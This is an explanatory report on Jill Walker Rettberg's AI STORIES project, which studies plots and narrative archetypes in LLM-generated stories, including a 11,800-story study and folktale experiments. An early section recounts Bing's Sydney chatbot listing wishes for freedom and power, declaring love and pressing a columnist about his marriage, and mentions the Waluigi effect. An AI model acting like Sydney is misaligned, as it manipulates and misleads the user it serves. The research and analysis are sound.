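# AI STORIES: Jill Walker Rettberg's ERC project on narrative archetypes in language models

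## The hypothesis, the research plan and the team

AI STORIES is a five-year research project at the University of Bergen in Norway that studies the stories large language models (LLMs) produce. Jill Walker Rettberg, a professor of digital culture, leads it, and the European Research Council (ERC) funds it with an Advanced Grant of 2.5 million euros for 2024 to 2029. An LLM is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text, its training data, and generates new text by predicting what comes next. Researchers have known for about a decade that language models pick up stereotypes from their training data. Rettberg's hypothesis is that LLMs pick up plots as well. Since most of the training data is in English and much of it is American, a model might write a story in flawless Norwegian that still has an American plot.

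### Sydney

*AI STORIES* (Rettberg, 2023), the proposal that won the grant, starts from the sentence "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you." A chatbot that Microsoft had built into its search engine Bing, using technology from OpenAI, generated it in a conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*. Rettberg dates the chatbot's release to January 2023, but Microsoft held its launch event on 7 February, according to *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist* (Pringle, 2023). The conversation took place a week later, on the evening of Valentine's Day, and Roose published his account, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), on 16 February.

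The conversation lasted two hours. Roose asked the chatbot about its name and its rules, then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that people hide, and asked it to describe its own with as little filtering as possible. The reply was a long list of wishes to be free, powerful and alive. After about an hour, the chatbot produced the "secret" that its real name was Sydney (Microsoft's internal code name), followed by the declaration of love. For most of the second hour, its output kept returning to that theme and repeated the claim that Roose was unhappily married. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave him advice on rakes, but soon returned to declarations of love.

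Rettberg thinks the program declared its love because it had learned from a great many stories, where such a declaration is "the sort of thing you would expect an AI to say". Readers wondered whether it was sentient or mad, but she thinks it was neither. *ERC wants to see what shapes the stories AI tells us*, the University of Bergen's announcement of the grant, gives a narrower hypothesis, that the declaration came from science fiction in which machines gain consciousness and human feelings.

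Roose had made the same guess about science fiction, but he also suggested that the questions about dark fantasies had made unhinged answers likely. Microsoft gave a similar explanation in a blog post that Pringle quotes, writing that long sessions can confuse the model and that it sometimes takes on the tone of the questions. These explanations are compatible with Rettberg's, since a conversation about a machine's hidden self already reads like the opening of a familiar story, and a text predictor would tend to continue it. Sydney gave rise to the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because outsiders cannot inspect what the model was trained on and nobody has run the same conversation with a model trained without science fiction.

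### From word bias to plot bias

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, the project's first large study, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) use the word "fjord" to explain how a program that predicts words could acquire a plot. A model breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns each one a vector, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Words that often occur together end up associated in this space. "Fjord" lies close to "Norway", "water" and "deep". If the training data is mostly American, it probably also lies close to "cruise" and to Elsa and Anna from Disney's *Frozen*. A model trained on the local newspaper of a fjord town would be more likely to associate it with ferries, bridges, factories and fishing.

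To write a story, the model takes the user's instruction (the prompt), calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Nobody has programmed in a plan for the plot or the rules of grammar, yet the sentences come out grammatical. The hypothesis relies on the idea that enough examples might teach a model the usual order of events in a story, just as they teach it the usual order of words in a sentence.

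The tools for describing an order of events come from narratology, the theoretical study of how narratives are built and told. One of its founding works is the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp's 1928 study of folktales. Propp ignored the wording of the tales and listed the types of event in them, with a symbol for each, so that a whole tale could shrink to a formula. Rettberg and Wigers reproduce this one:

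$$\beta^3\ \delta^1\ A^1\ B^1\ C\uparrow\ H^1\text{-}I^1\ K^4\ \downarrow\ w^\circ$$

| Symbol | Type of event | In this tale |
|---|---|---|
| β³ | Someone leaves home | A tsar's three daughters go out walking |
| δ¹ | Someone breaks a prohibition | They stay too long in the garden |
| A¹ | A villain does harm | A dragon kidnaps them |
| B¹ | Word of the harm gets out | A call for help goes out |
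| C↑ | Heroes agree to act and set off | Three heroes begin a quest |
| H¹-I¹ | Struggle and victory | They fight the dragon three times and win |
| K⁴ | The heroes undo the harm | They rescue the daughters |
| ↓ | Return | The heroes come home |
| w° | Reward | They receive a reward |

The small raised numbers mark variants. For example, a warning to the hero has the symbol γ, with γ¹ for a prohibition ("don't say anything") and γ² for its reverse, an order to do something. Propp noticed that one could also compose new tales from the symbols. Programmers later built story generators on that principle, among them TALE-SPIN in the 1970s, with the story rules written explicitly into the code. An LLM has no such rules. The literary scholar Hannes Bajohr calls its storytelling "surface narration", because each sentence follows sensibly from the one before but the whole may lack coherence.

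With this vocabulary, Rettberg can distinguish the proposed bias in plot from the more familiar representational bias, a skew in how a text depicts groups of people. Representational bias can arise simply from which words appear close together. In most collections of text, "she" occurs near "nurse" more often than near "doctor", so a model will tend to make its nurses women and its doctors men. A plot bias would lie in the sequence of events. A developer could balance the men and women among a model's nurses and doctors, and the model could still end every children's story with the villain's death. Rettberg and Wigers call this plot-level bias narrative standardisation, meaning that stories for different cultures all get the same structure.

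The project's central term, narrative archetype, is much looser than Propp's functions. Rettberg and Wigers use it for every feature of a story deeper than word choice and style. Examples include the requirement that something must happen, stock characters such as the trickster, the granting of three wishes, and the wedding at the end. This wide definition makes part of the hypothesis easy to confirm, because an LLM's stories will almost certainly have some regularity above the level of the sentence. The claims that are harder to confirm are that particular archetypes can be traced to particular training texts, and that they belong to one culture and turn up in stories meant for another.

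The two research questions in Rettberg's proposal correspond roughly to those two claims. The first is how narrative archetypes in training data shape the way large language models function and the texts they generate. The second is to what extent the narrative archetypes of different cultures make machine learning models culturally specific. Both questions are about models, and how people understand AI comes up only through cases like Sydney, where readers had to decide how to interpret a machine that talked like a character from fiction.

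### Cardamom Town and the loss of local stories

Rettberg's main example of a culturally specific story is *Folk og røvere i Kardemomme by* (*When the Robbers Came to Cardamom Town*), a children's book and musical by Thorbjørn Egner that almost everyone who grew up in Norway or Denmark since the 1950s knows. Three comical robbers steal food because they are hungry and do not understand that people need to work. The townspeople catch them taking sausages and chocolate, a kind police officer and the neighbours reform them, and the robbers eventually save the town from a fire. Rettberg contrasts this with Disney films, whose villains come to a bad end, and with Hollywood heist and gangster films, which make crime glamorous. She argues that the Norwegian story lends cultural support to a justice system that puts rehabilitation before punishment, because stories give people "templates to live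 by".

She took the example to a wider audience in an essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives* (2024). The essay opens with her search, in Norwegian, for instructions on installing a tumble dryer. The pages she found assumed a gas dryer, which Norwegians do not use, or electrical configurations that do not exist in Norway. They were evidently machine translations of instructions written for other countries. Rettberg fears a similar problem with stories. As companies build generative AI into search engines and word processors, its homogenised American narratives could crowd out stories like Egner's, and with them some of a society's ways of thinking about, for example, a thief. She published a second essay, "Repeating Ourselves with Generative AI", in the journal *CounterText* in December 2024.

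The dryer example shows that text can be fluent in a language and useless in the country where people speak it. It shows nothing about plots, and the burial of Cardamom Town is a prediction. A literary scholar at Columbia University replied in the same magazine, in *Drowning in a Mechanical Chorus* (2024), that the dominance of English online reflects the economic weight of the American technology industry. The scholar agrees that a model trained on Norwegian texts, including folktales and children's stories, would serve Norwegians better, but argues that no engineering can make a model fairer than the world it represents. Rettberg and Wigers give a reason to doubt that last claim. They point out that an LLM models its training texts, which can be more skewed than the world. English Wikipedia has fewer articles about women than their careers would warrant, and it dwells more on their families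 than on men's. A different choice of texts could correct at least that part of the skew.

### What Rettberg does not claim

The archetypes in Rettberg's hypothesis belong to nations or other cultural groups, change over time and overlap. She rejects the idea of one story that underlies all others, like the hero's journey that Joseph Campbell described in 1949, and worries that LLMs will replace many sets of archetypes with one. She also rejects hard determinism, because people draw on archetypes but also parody them, remix them and rebel against them. A purely structural analysis of human storytelling therefore leaves too much out. She suggests that it may suit machine-made stories better, because a machine only continues patterns.

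That suggestion rests on a particular view of LLMs. In the proposal, Rettberg accepts the description of them as "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues coined in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. However, the University of Bergen's current web page for the project, *AI Stories*, presents it as a challenge to this view, on the grounds that narrative structure may matter more in generated text than vocabulary or grammar.

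The two statements conflict as worded, but Rettberg's March 2026 blog post *Do LLMs normalise or idealise* suggests a way to reconcile them. In it, she objects to the implication that LLM output is random. An LLM asked a thousand times for a random number will give 42 more often than any other, presumably because of the running joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. One can hold both that a model understands nothing and that culture, rather than chance, determines much of what it writes.

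The same post raises a bigger difficulty for the hypothesis. It reports a discussion in Bergen of an article by Ryan Heuser, who found that LLM-written poems rhymed far more than human poems from any historical period. Chatbots rhymed even more than "base" models, which have not gone through post-training. In that later stage, developers make a model helpful and train it to avoid unwanted content, often using human ratings. The group concluded that Heuser had paid too little attention to post-training, in which hurried and badly paid raters may reward whatever looks most like a poem. Rettberg now leans towards "normalisation" as the term for what a model does with its training data and, more tentatively, "idealisation" for what post-training adds.

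The same argument applies to plots. If a chatbot's stories all end in reconciliation, the cause could be the stories in its training data or later training based on raters who preferred pleasant answers. The hypothesis concerns only the first. The 2023 proposal mentions the later training only briefly, as something the team might itself add to existing models.

### The plan

Rettberg divides the project into three overlapping stages. In the first, the team reviews work in narratology, anthropology, linguistics and the critical study of datasets to describe the kinds of narrative in the training data. The planned result is a co-written book, *A Narratology of Datasets*. In the second stage, which begins after 18 months, the team tests the hypothesis. In the third, it turns the findings into a general theory, in a book with the working title *A Narratology of AI*, and into advice for developers,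 teachers and policymakers.

For the second stage, Rettberg planned two kinds of experiment. The simpler is to prompt commercial LLMs in many different ways and work backwards from the output, since companies such as OpenAI and Google reveal little about their systems. The other is to train new models, each on a single kind of story. Rettberg's candidates include Norwegian folktales, climate fiction by Indigenous Australians, nineteenth-century children's books, and fan fiction based on the Norwegian teenage drama *SKAM*. The team might also mix genres or deliberately alter the training texts to see what changes. These models would be small and odd, but the team would know which stories they were trained on, which it cannot know for commercial models. If a model trained only on Norwegian folktales ended its stories differently from one trained only on *SKAM* fan fiction, the training stories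 would be the obvious explanation.

A researcher who expects to find the training data's three wishes in the output will tend to find them when comparing the two. Rettberg therefore proposes shuffling the outputs, automating the analysis, or using coders who know nothing about the project. She still planned for most of the research to be close reading, because in her view narrative is not an exact science.

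Three case studies provide a cultural contrast with the "default" stories of American models. Rettberg chose Scandinavia and Australia from personal knowledge, as she has an Australian family and has lived mostly in Norway since she was eight. The third was to be India or Nigeria, depending on whom the project hired. Both have a large English-speaking culture and a narrative tradition far from the American one. The University of Bergen now names India. The Scandinavian case is under way. *Is This Norway*, a conference paper by project researcher Refsum, compares landscape in traditional Norwegian folktales and in LLM-generated imitations.

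The proposal also cites the "Waluigi effect", an idea from online AI forums that Cleo Nardo described on LessWrong in 2023. The name comes from Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games. The idea is that training a model to play a well-behaved character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out, partly because fiction often pairs the two. Rettberg considers it intriguing but untested. It would fit the Sydney case fairly well, since Roose had asked for a shadow self.

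Rettberg calls the research high-risk and says it may disprove her hypothesis. Even then, the project would produce narratological tools for analysing both the web texts typical of training data and the output of LLMs. If the computational work failed, the team could fall back on ordinary literary analysis. This is a sensible way to protect five years of work. However, the proposal sets no threshold for how weak the match between training stories and output would have to be to refute the hypothesis, which makes the project less reassuring as a test.

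### The team and its progress

CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, lists AI STORIES in the 2023 round of ERC Advanced Grants, a scheme for established researchers. By the University of Bergen's count, Rettberg's proposal was one of 255 successful ones out of 1,829. It is her second ERC grant, after one for work on machine vision. The project is based at the university's Center for Digital Narrative, which she co-directs with Scott Rettberg.

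As of late 2026, the University of Bergen lists three postdoctoral fellows, Anne Sigrid Refsum, Jessica Witte and Zahra Rizvi. Refsum, a scholar of Scandinavian literature, works on folktales and chatbot dialogues, and Witte develops computational methods for studying how LLMs construct narratives. The doctoral candidate is Mick With Berland, whose thesis is titled "The Empire of AI". Mahaut de Vareilles is research adviser and impact manager, Tone Merete Bruvik manages the data, and Elise Marie Strand Hagen is research assistant. The university also advertised a doctoral post in data visualisation, starting in late 2026 or January 2027.

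According to the plan's timetable, the testing stage should now be well advanced. The prompting half is well advanced, with a published study of 11,800 generated stories and several smaller studies, but nothing from the training half has appeared yet. The project's CORDIS results page, *Narrative Archetypes for Artificial Intelligence*, listed two articles and no model in May 2026, and the publications on Rettberg's University of Bergen staff page included no model in October. The published experiments therefore rely on commercial LLMs whose training data is largely secret. They can show what sort of stories these models generate, but tracing a plot back to its source texts is much harder without a model trained on texts the researchers chose themselves.

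## One plot for 236 countries: the study of 11,800 generated stories

In January 2025, Rettberg and her colleague Hermann Wigers ran the largest of the project's experiments with commercial models. They wrote a script that sent OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini the same request thousands of times: "Write a 1500 word potential {demonym} story". The script replaced {demonym} with a nationality such as "Norwegian", "Angolan" or "American". If the hypothesis is right, a model trained mostly on American text should give other countries American plots. Nearly all the countries got the same plot, in which someone in a small town solves a minor problem by reviving local tradition and organising a community event.

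### Making and reading the stories

Rettberg and Wigers started from Statistics Norway's list of 252 countries and territories and dropped those without a demonym, such as the uninhabited Heard Island and McDonald Islands. They generated 50 stories for each of the remaining 236 between 13 and 19 January, 11,800 in all. On 25 February they added 50 stories with no nationality in the prompt, to see the model's "default" story. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *A dataset of 1500-word stories generated by gpt-4o-mini for 236 nationalities*, released the stories for anyone to reuse.

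They kept the prompt short to see what the model would write with as little human input as possible, although a writer who develops a story in conversation with a model gets better results. They included the word "potential" because without it, in their early tests in 2023, the model often summarised existing novels. (They write that these tests used gpt-4o-mini, but OpenAI announced that model in July 2024, in *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), so the tests must have used an older one.) When they dropped the word in a later test, most stories came out in the language of the country, and they wanted English because it was easier to analyse. Even with "potential" in the prompt, most of the French, German and Indonesian stories and many of the Danish ones were not in English, while all the Norwegian ones were.

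The stories run to almost 20 million words, or about 200 novels, so nobody read them all. Software counted words and phrases across the whole set. Rettberg did most of the close reading, on the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories, and sampled stories from many other countries. She and Wigers found that after about ten stories from a country, the same content kept recurring. Colleagues from various countries also read stories about places they knew. Word counts cover every story but cannot detect a plot, and the four sets Rettberg read closely make up less than 2% of the total. An automatic analysis of the stories' emotions adds little. The program was trained on tweets and could handle only 300 to 400 words, so gpt-4o-mini first had to summarize each story in 50 words.

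The most frequent word is "heart", followed by "story", "feel", "spirit" and "village". In three quarters of the countries, "heart" occurs at least about 350 times in the 50 stories, or about seven times per story. Some words vary much more by country. "Spirit" and "village" are rare in the American stories, which have "small towns" and nothing supernatural, and "tree" is far more common in the Palestinian stories than anywhere else.

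### The shared plot and its variants

Rettberg and Wigers compare the plot with traditional Norwegian folktales about Askeladden, the "Ash Lad". The table shows the plot's American and Norwegian versions alongside those folktales.

| Stage | American stories | Norwegian stories | Askeladden folktales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | A woman returns to her small hometown after stressful years in the city | A girl lives in a village by a fjord or mountain, or returns to it | Askeladden leaves his oppressive family to seek his fortune |
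| Problem | A friend or neighbour tells her that the town is losing its people, its history or its old buildings | A forest spirit warns her that people and nature are out of balance | Opponents stand in his way |
| Solution | She organises a community event | She organises the village or comes to terms with herself | He beats them with simple tricks |
| Ending | The town revives and she stays | The village becomes a beacon of sustainability, unity or courage | He wins the princess and half the kingdom and never looks back |

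A story for Ghana has the same outline. The elders are weary and the young are absorbed in their smartphones, so the protagonist organises a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. Some of the Indian stories start differently, with a heroine who wants to leave her village for an education, but in many of them she comes back.

In the American set, 23 of the 50 titles begin with "The Last Train", and 14 of those are "The Last Train Home". The station is often derelict, a reminder of better days. Where trains still run, they take people away to the city, and newcomers arrive by bus. In one exception, the protagonist restores the station and gets an old steam train running again. The train stands for a lost past in these stories, while Rettberg and Wigers point out that in twentieth-century American literature it often stood for progress, or for machinery intruding on the countryside.

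They also suggest that the American plot may come from the Hallmark channel's television films. A *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark and Lifetime holiday films found that in 40% of them the heroine returns to the small town where she grew up. Summaries of such films are common on the web, and self-published romance novels, which use similar plots, are probably in the training data too. This is the best link the study offers between a plot and a body of texts. However, Hallmark films are romances and the generated stories contain almost no romance, so if the plot came from these films, the love story was somehow removed.

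The Norwegian titles are just as repetitive. Of the 50 stories, 20 are called "The Whispering Pines", and 41 have titles containing some form of "whisper", "secret" or "echo". The heroine is usually Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin. Rettberg and Wigers object that Freya is a very rare name in Norway today and that deep forests of towering pines do not usually grow beside fjords. "Whispering pines" is also the most frequent noun phrase in the stories for Andorra.

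The plot reverses Askeladden's, which is striking, but the comparison is loose. The prompt asked for a "Norwegian story", not a folktale, and plenty of modern Norwegian fiction has nothing to do with winning half a kingdom. The contrast shows that the model did not default to the best-known Norwegian plot, but not how far its stories are from what Norwegians write now.

In the Palestinian and Israeli stories, the olive tree is the central symbol. Palestinian characters "stand together", "stand firm" and "fight for justice", but the words "attack", "gun" and "kill" do not occur. In one story, soldiers drive the villagers into a refugee camp. A journalist hears of them, the villagers paint murals, people protest in cities around the world, and a peace agreement lets everyone go home. In another, soldiers with batons assault a group of boys who are joking among the olive trees. The village responds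 with marches, tree planting and a festival, but the soldiers come back and the story ends with the struggle unresolved.

Most of the Israeli stories have a protagonist who has one Jewish and one Arab parent, or who befriends an Arab neighbour. The friends win over hostile locals with a festival, an artwork or stories about their lives. "War" often means the Second World War or the war of 1948. The opponents are vague, such as masked people who try to destroy an artwork about peace, or a developer who wants to build hotels on an olive grove. The Israeli and Palestinian sets are the most interesting exception to the claim of a single plot. The remedy is the same as in the stories for Norway or Ohio, but the Palestinian stories, unlike the Israeli ones, can have an army as the opponent and can end without reconciliation.

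### Plot as a separate kind of bias

Rettberg and Wigers call the Norway of pines and Freyas a *synthetic imaginary*, the picture of a country that a model's outputs express, as distinct from what people there imagine. They take the term from Elena Pilipets and colleagues, who used it in a 2024 study of how image generators tone down war and protest. "Synthetic" suits them because it means both artificial and put together from parts. They disagree with scholars who regard the output of generative AI as humanity's collective imagination, because the training data is a lopsided selection of human texts. In their view, most of the stories describe a country from outside.

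Word associations can produce this kind of distortion without a plot, adding fjords and Freyas one sentence at a time. Rettberg and Wigers therefore place representational bias at the level of Bajohr's surface narration, and narrative standardisation at a deeper level. Their results do not fit well with a strict reading of Bajohr, because a program that only chained plausible sentences together should wander, yet these stories repeatedly reach much the same resolution after 1,500 words.

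An incident during publication illustrates the difference between surface and structure. The journal ran the manuscript through an AI editing tool, which Americanised the spelling, changed the wording of quotations and turned "demonym" into "denomination". The authors could spot and reverse these surface changes, and the tool did not alter the article's structure. If a future version nudged every article towards the same structure, the changes would be harder to spot.

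In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure something close to whether the plot is independent of the national details. They distinguish two ways of adapting a story to a country. In "templated" localisation, Mark buys coffee in Chicago after baseball practice and returns the extra change, and Biren buys tea in Bangalore after cricket practice and does the same. In "holistic" localisation the events change too, so the honest Indian character is a rickshaw driver who makes a U-turn in Mumbai traffic to return a passenger's bag.

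Bhatt and colleagues asked five models for children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities, with five attempts at each, which gave 120,625 stories per model. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Meta's Llama and one of Google's Gemma. For each word $w$ and nationality $c$, they calculated how strongly the two go together, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

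$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w,c)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}}{-\ln p(w,c)}$$

The score is 0 if the word is no more common in stories for that nationality than chance would predict, and 1 if the two only occur together. They then trained a classifier to guess a story's nationality, and blanked out the highest-scoring words, a few more at a time, to see when it would fail. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.968 on the intact GPT-4o mini stories. After they blanked out the top 11% of words, it did no better than random guessing, which would score 0.005. For the other models, they had to blank out between 9% and 17% of words to get the same result. The classifier's score fell more slowly when they blanked out random words.

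A classifier could also fail because the remaining text was a jumble, so Bhatt and colleagues checked whether the stripped stories resembled each other. For each pair of stories on the same topic, they calculated the share of all four-word sequences that appeared in both. For GPT-4o mini stories about different nationalities, the share rose from 1.6% to 2.1% when the national words were removed. For stories about the same nationality, it was 2.5%. By this measure, stories about different nationalities were about 83% as similar as stories about the same one. The opening "there lived a young boy named", followed by a blank, appeared for all 193 nationalities.

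This is good evidence for Rettberg and Wigers's view that most of what makes a generated story "Norwegian" comes from a small set of words. It is weaker evidence for their view of plot, because four-word sequences measure wording, and two stories can share every event without sharing a phrase. The classifier had also trained only on intact stories, so it had learned to rely on the obvious words. One trained on blanked-out stories might have picked up subtler differences. Bhatt and colleagues note that some signal of nationality remains.

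The researchers also checked the national words against a collection of known stereotypes. Of the 61 countries with any matches, 19 had words that raters found offensive on average, and most of those 19 were in Africa and West Asia. A single story can therefore have both a demeaning stereotype and a plot that has nothing to do with the country, and replacing the stereotype would not change the plot.

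### What causes the sameness

Rettberg and Wigers leave open why the stories are so alike. They ask whether their own prompt caused it. They also suggest that filtering the training data and training the model further made the Palestinian and Israeli stories bland. These are serious alternatives to the project's hypothesis.

The prompt is a problem for this hypothesis because it asks for something typical of a country. A person asked to write a short "Norwegian story" for a stranger might also reach for fjords, grandmothers and tradition, and a community rediscovering its heritage is an obvious plot for any country. On this reading, the American stories respond to the same request as the others, and the resemblance does not show that they are the source. The 50 stories generated without a nationality could help test the hypothesis, which would look stronger if they too were about women going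 home to small American towns, but the 2025 article does not describe them. The experiment by Bhatt and colleagues shows that the sameness does not depend on the word "potential" or on OpenAI's models. It cannot rule out the effect of naming a nationality, since their prompts also did that.

Filtering of the training data could explain the missing guns and perhaps the missing romance. OpenAI has never published gpt-4o-mini's training data, so Rettberg and Wigers use GPT-3's as a guide. In 2020 that was 60% filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive, 22% pages that Reddit users had recommended, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. They cite research showing that filters for such web data also removed legitimate pages about same-sex marriage, and that one definition of "toxic" language covers flirtation. OpenAI confirms that it filtered hate speech and adult content out of gpt-4o-mini's training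 data, though its examples do not include violence. If filtering is responsible, the plots do come from the training data, but they reflect what a company removed from it as much as they reflect American culture.

The article makes a factual mistake about the third candidate, post-training. It describes gpt-4o-mini as part of OpenAI's "o-series" and says that the model was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, meaning that it learned to reason step by step before answering. It also cites scores for how reliably the model refuses harmful requests. All of this comes from the system card that OpenAI (2025) published for two other models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025, three months after Rettberg and Wigers generated most of the stories. GPT-4o mini is not one of the reasoning models, though its name is easy to confuse with o4-mini. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o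 mini describes ordinary post-training with human feedback. The mistake is in the July 2025 preprint. Rettberg's project page now lists the article under 2026.

The error weakens the argument only slightly, because human feedback could make stories bland without any training in reasoning, much as post-training seems to have strengthened the habit of rhyming in Heuser's study. A direct test would be to give the same prompt to the base and post-trained versions of one model. If the base model's stories varied widely and the chatbot's all ended in a festival, post-training would be the main cause. Bhatt and colleagues tested five models that were all post-trained, so their results cannot settle the question. The AI STORIES team could settle it with the models it plans to train on single kinds of story.

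Rettberg and Wigers also attribute the preference for stability over change to LLMs identifying correlations rather than causes and having little sense of time, which they say leaves the stories with hardly any development. This explanation seems too general, because training texts are full of murders, revolutions and ruined marriages, and a program that continues patterns should be able to continue those. Something more specific must explain the preference for festivals.

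The choice of model also limits the evidence. OpenAI sold gpt-4o-mini as a small, cheap model, and it is now several generations old, so a larger or newer one might vary its plots more. Rettberg and Wigers state that human stories are far more diverse, but they did not collect any for comparison. People can also produce hundreds of similar stories when the format rewards it, as the Hallmark films show. A fair comparison would give 50 Norwegians the same instruction and word limit.

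The article doesn't count how many of the 11,800 stories follow the shared plot. It reports "most" for the sets that Rettberg read closely, and she was looking for a pattern that her own hypothesis had suggested. The independent coders proposed in her grant application could use the 50-word summaries of every story in the public dataset instead of reading all 20 million words. They would still have to check a sample against the full texts, because gpt-4o-mini also wrote the summaries and may have made the stories seem more alike than they are.

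## AI stories and human stories compared: a folktale, endings and a crime novel

The study of 11,800 generated stories did not compare them with human ones. Three later pieces of research from the project compare AI stories with a traditional folktale, a collection of stories from Reddit and a bestselling crime novel. All three are small or preliminary, but some of their findings can be checked against a much larger study from outside the project, with 10,272 human stories.

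### A Norwegian folktale with German details

"The Sweetheart in the Forest" comes from the collections of Peter Christen Asbjørnsen and Jørgen Moe, the canonical source of Norwegian folktales. A rich and handsome man courts a young woman and invites her to his house. He promises to mark the way with peas but scatters them a day early, so she arrives while he is out. The house is beautiful and full of riches. A caged bird tells her to be bold, but not too bold. Further in, she finds buckets of blood and the bodies of women, and hides under a bed. Her suitor comes in with another woman, tears off the woman's clothes and gold, chops off her finger to get at a ring, and murders her. The finger bounces under the bed. A boy who works for the man lets the young woman escape. At her engagement party with the suitor, she recounts everything she saw as if it were a dream, then holds up the finger.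 The guests kill the man and burn him and his house.

The tale is type 955, "The Robber Bridegroom", in the Aarne-Thompson-Uther (ATU) index of folktales. The Brothers Grimm's version has the same title. Refsum (2025), in *"The Sweetheart in the Forest" and the Synthetic Storytellers*, counts nine recorded Norwegian variants, all from the west and southwest of the country. They share the visit, the hiding place, the murder, the finger and the punishment, but differ in almost everything else. In one, the girl will only marry a man with a silver nose, and a robber with a silver nose appears. In another, her father knows that the man is a murderer, but she runs away to him anyway. In one, the man has a name and an address by the post road at Spind, and in another he belongs to the mythical underground people and vanishes when the truth comes out.

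Between 10 and 22 September 2025, Refsum collected 32 tales from ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude, using their public websites without logging in. The two prompts were in Norwegian and deliberately simple. One asked for the folktale by its title, and the other asked for "a Norwegian version of the folktale type ATU 955".

The title alone rarely produced the right tale. Most results were new stories in folktale style, and several borrowed from "East of the Sun and West of the Moon" and "White Bear King Valemon", two Norwegian tales in which the heroine searches for a lover who is a polar bear by day. The ATU number worked better, but the stories it produced resembled the Grimm version more than any Norwegian one.

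| Detail | Norwegian variants | Grimm version | Generated tales of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl's feelings | Usually no objection to the suitor | She dislikes him | She dislikes him |
| The house | Beautiful and grand | Gloomy | Dark, derelict or dirty, with two exceptions |
| Cannibalism | A reference in two of the nine | Explicit | Explicit in most |
| A bird that gives the warning | In two of the nine | Yes | In two, with stray birds in other tales |

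These small details are better evidence of borrowing than a similar plot would be, especially the gloomy house, which spoils the story because the warning in the Norwegian variants is frightening when the house is so lovely. Refsum thinks the Grimm version is probably more common in the training data than the others because English-speaking countries have used it in education for generations. If so, one culture's story has displaced another's, as Rettberg's hypothesis predicts. However, the displacing story is German, and the prompt led to it by including the number ATU 955, which is listed under the Grimms' title. A request in Norwegian that summarised the plot without the number would be a fairer test.

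The models also largely left out the sexual violence that the traditional tale strongly implies. Only one generated tale mentions torn-off clothes, and in most of them the robbers want to eat the woman. Refsum argues that this turns a story about men's violence against the women they are courting into grotesque body horror. Post-training or content filters may be responsible. On 22 September, ChatGPT began a text very close to the Norwegian original but stopped halfway, citing its usage policy. This suggests that at least one model could produce something like the Norwegian tale and that a safety rule prevented it.

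The models often added strange details. Refsum uses the term "floating" for motifs and images that have become detached from the tale they belong to. In one Gemini story, the heroine sees a red handbag with a diamond ring in it, and when she later holds out her hand as proof, a bloody ring of flesh lies there. That story has no cannibalism, so the flesh looks like a leftover from the Grimms' cannibals. A DeepSeek story has a flock of helpful birds, much like those in Disney's *Cinderella*, and in a Claude story dead birds hang from the suitor's ceiling.

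The generated tales also explain far more than the traditional ones. Traditional listeners knew from other tales that a promising start means trouble, so the teller didn't have to point out the danger. In the generated versions, the girl notices "something cold in his eyes". Claude added a moral about trusting one's intuition. Half of the 32 tales end with "happily ever after", and in some of these the survivor marries a nice, honest man in a final sentence. DeepSeek appended a list of "Norwegian features", which included cured meat, a barn and punishments that were psychological rather than violent. In Asbjørnsen's tale, by contrast, the guests burn the man's body.

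Even the original tale is an uncertain standard for what counts as Norwegian, because it had already absorbed foreign material before an editor made it more Norwegian. Moe heard it in 1847 from Karen Ancher Huss, a clergyman's daughter who had married a landless farmer, and he suspected that her stories came from books. Her tales have palaces, roses and sandy beaches. The caged bird is a parrot in Moe's manuscript but an ordinary bird in the printed version.

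The journal published the reviewers' comments and Refsum's answers as *Review Reports* (2025). Two of the three reviewers asked for little more than missing references and light copy-editing. The third, Peter Maber, found the article sound and often insightful but wanted a fuller justification of the method, saw "quite a lot of speculation", and wrote that the question "so what?" still arose at the end. He also asked how the models' floating motifs related to those in traditional tales. Refsum's reply deals mostly with wording and references and does not answer that question. The question matters because human tellers mix tales too. One folklorist titled a Norwegian variant of this tale "Bluebeard", after a different story. To show that LLMs mix motifs in their own way, the planned follow-up articles would need to count floating motifs in both the generated and the traditional tales.

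### Emotional arcs and longer endings

Jessica Witte, the project's computational researcher, compared many more texts in a 2026 preprint. She used the stories that Rettberg and Wigers generated with gpt-4o-mini and human stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write them up. The human stories are from before 2022, so they predate ChatGPT. According to Rettberg's blog post *AI-generated stories have longer endings than human stories*, Witte compared the emotional arcs of the two sets and found a distinct difference in how they end.

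An emotional arc is a curve that shows how positive or negative the language of a story is from beginning to end. As *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) explains, the usual method scores the sentiment of individual words or segments and smooths the scores into a time series. In the simplest version, each word $w_i$ has a score $s(w_i)$, low for "murder" and high for "festival", and a window of $L$ words slides through the text. The height of the curve at position $t$ is the average score inside the window:

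$$E(t)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=t}^{t+L-1}s(w_i)$$

The curves of long and short stories can be overlaid if position is measured as a percentage of the story's length. In 2016, Andrew Reagan and colleagues used a sliding window to sort stories into six basic arcs, such as a steady rise, or a fall followed by a rise. These arcs differ from plot, and *The AI Fiction Paradox* points out that nearly plotless novels by Virginia Woolf and Marcel Proust have strong emotional arcs. Witte's finding therefore concerns the emotional shape of the generated stories. It fits the festivals and reconciliations that Rettberg found by reading, but does not confirm the sequence of events that leads to them.

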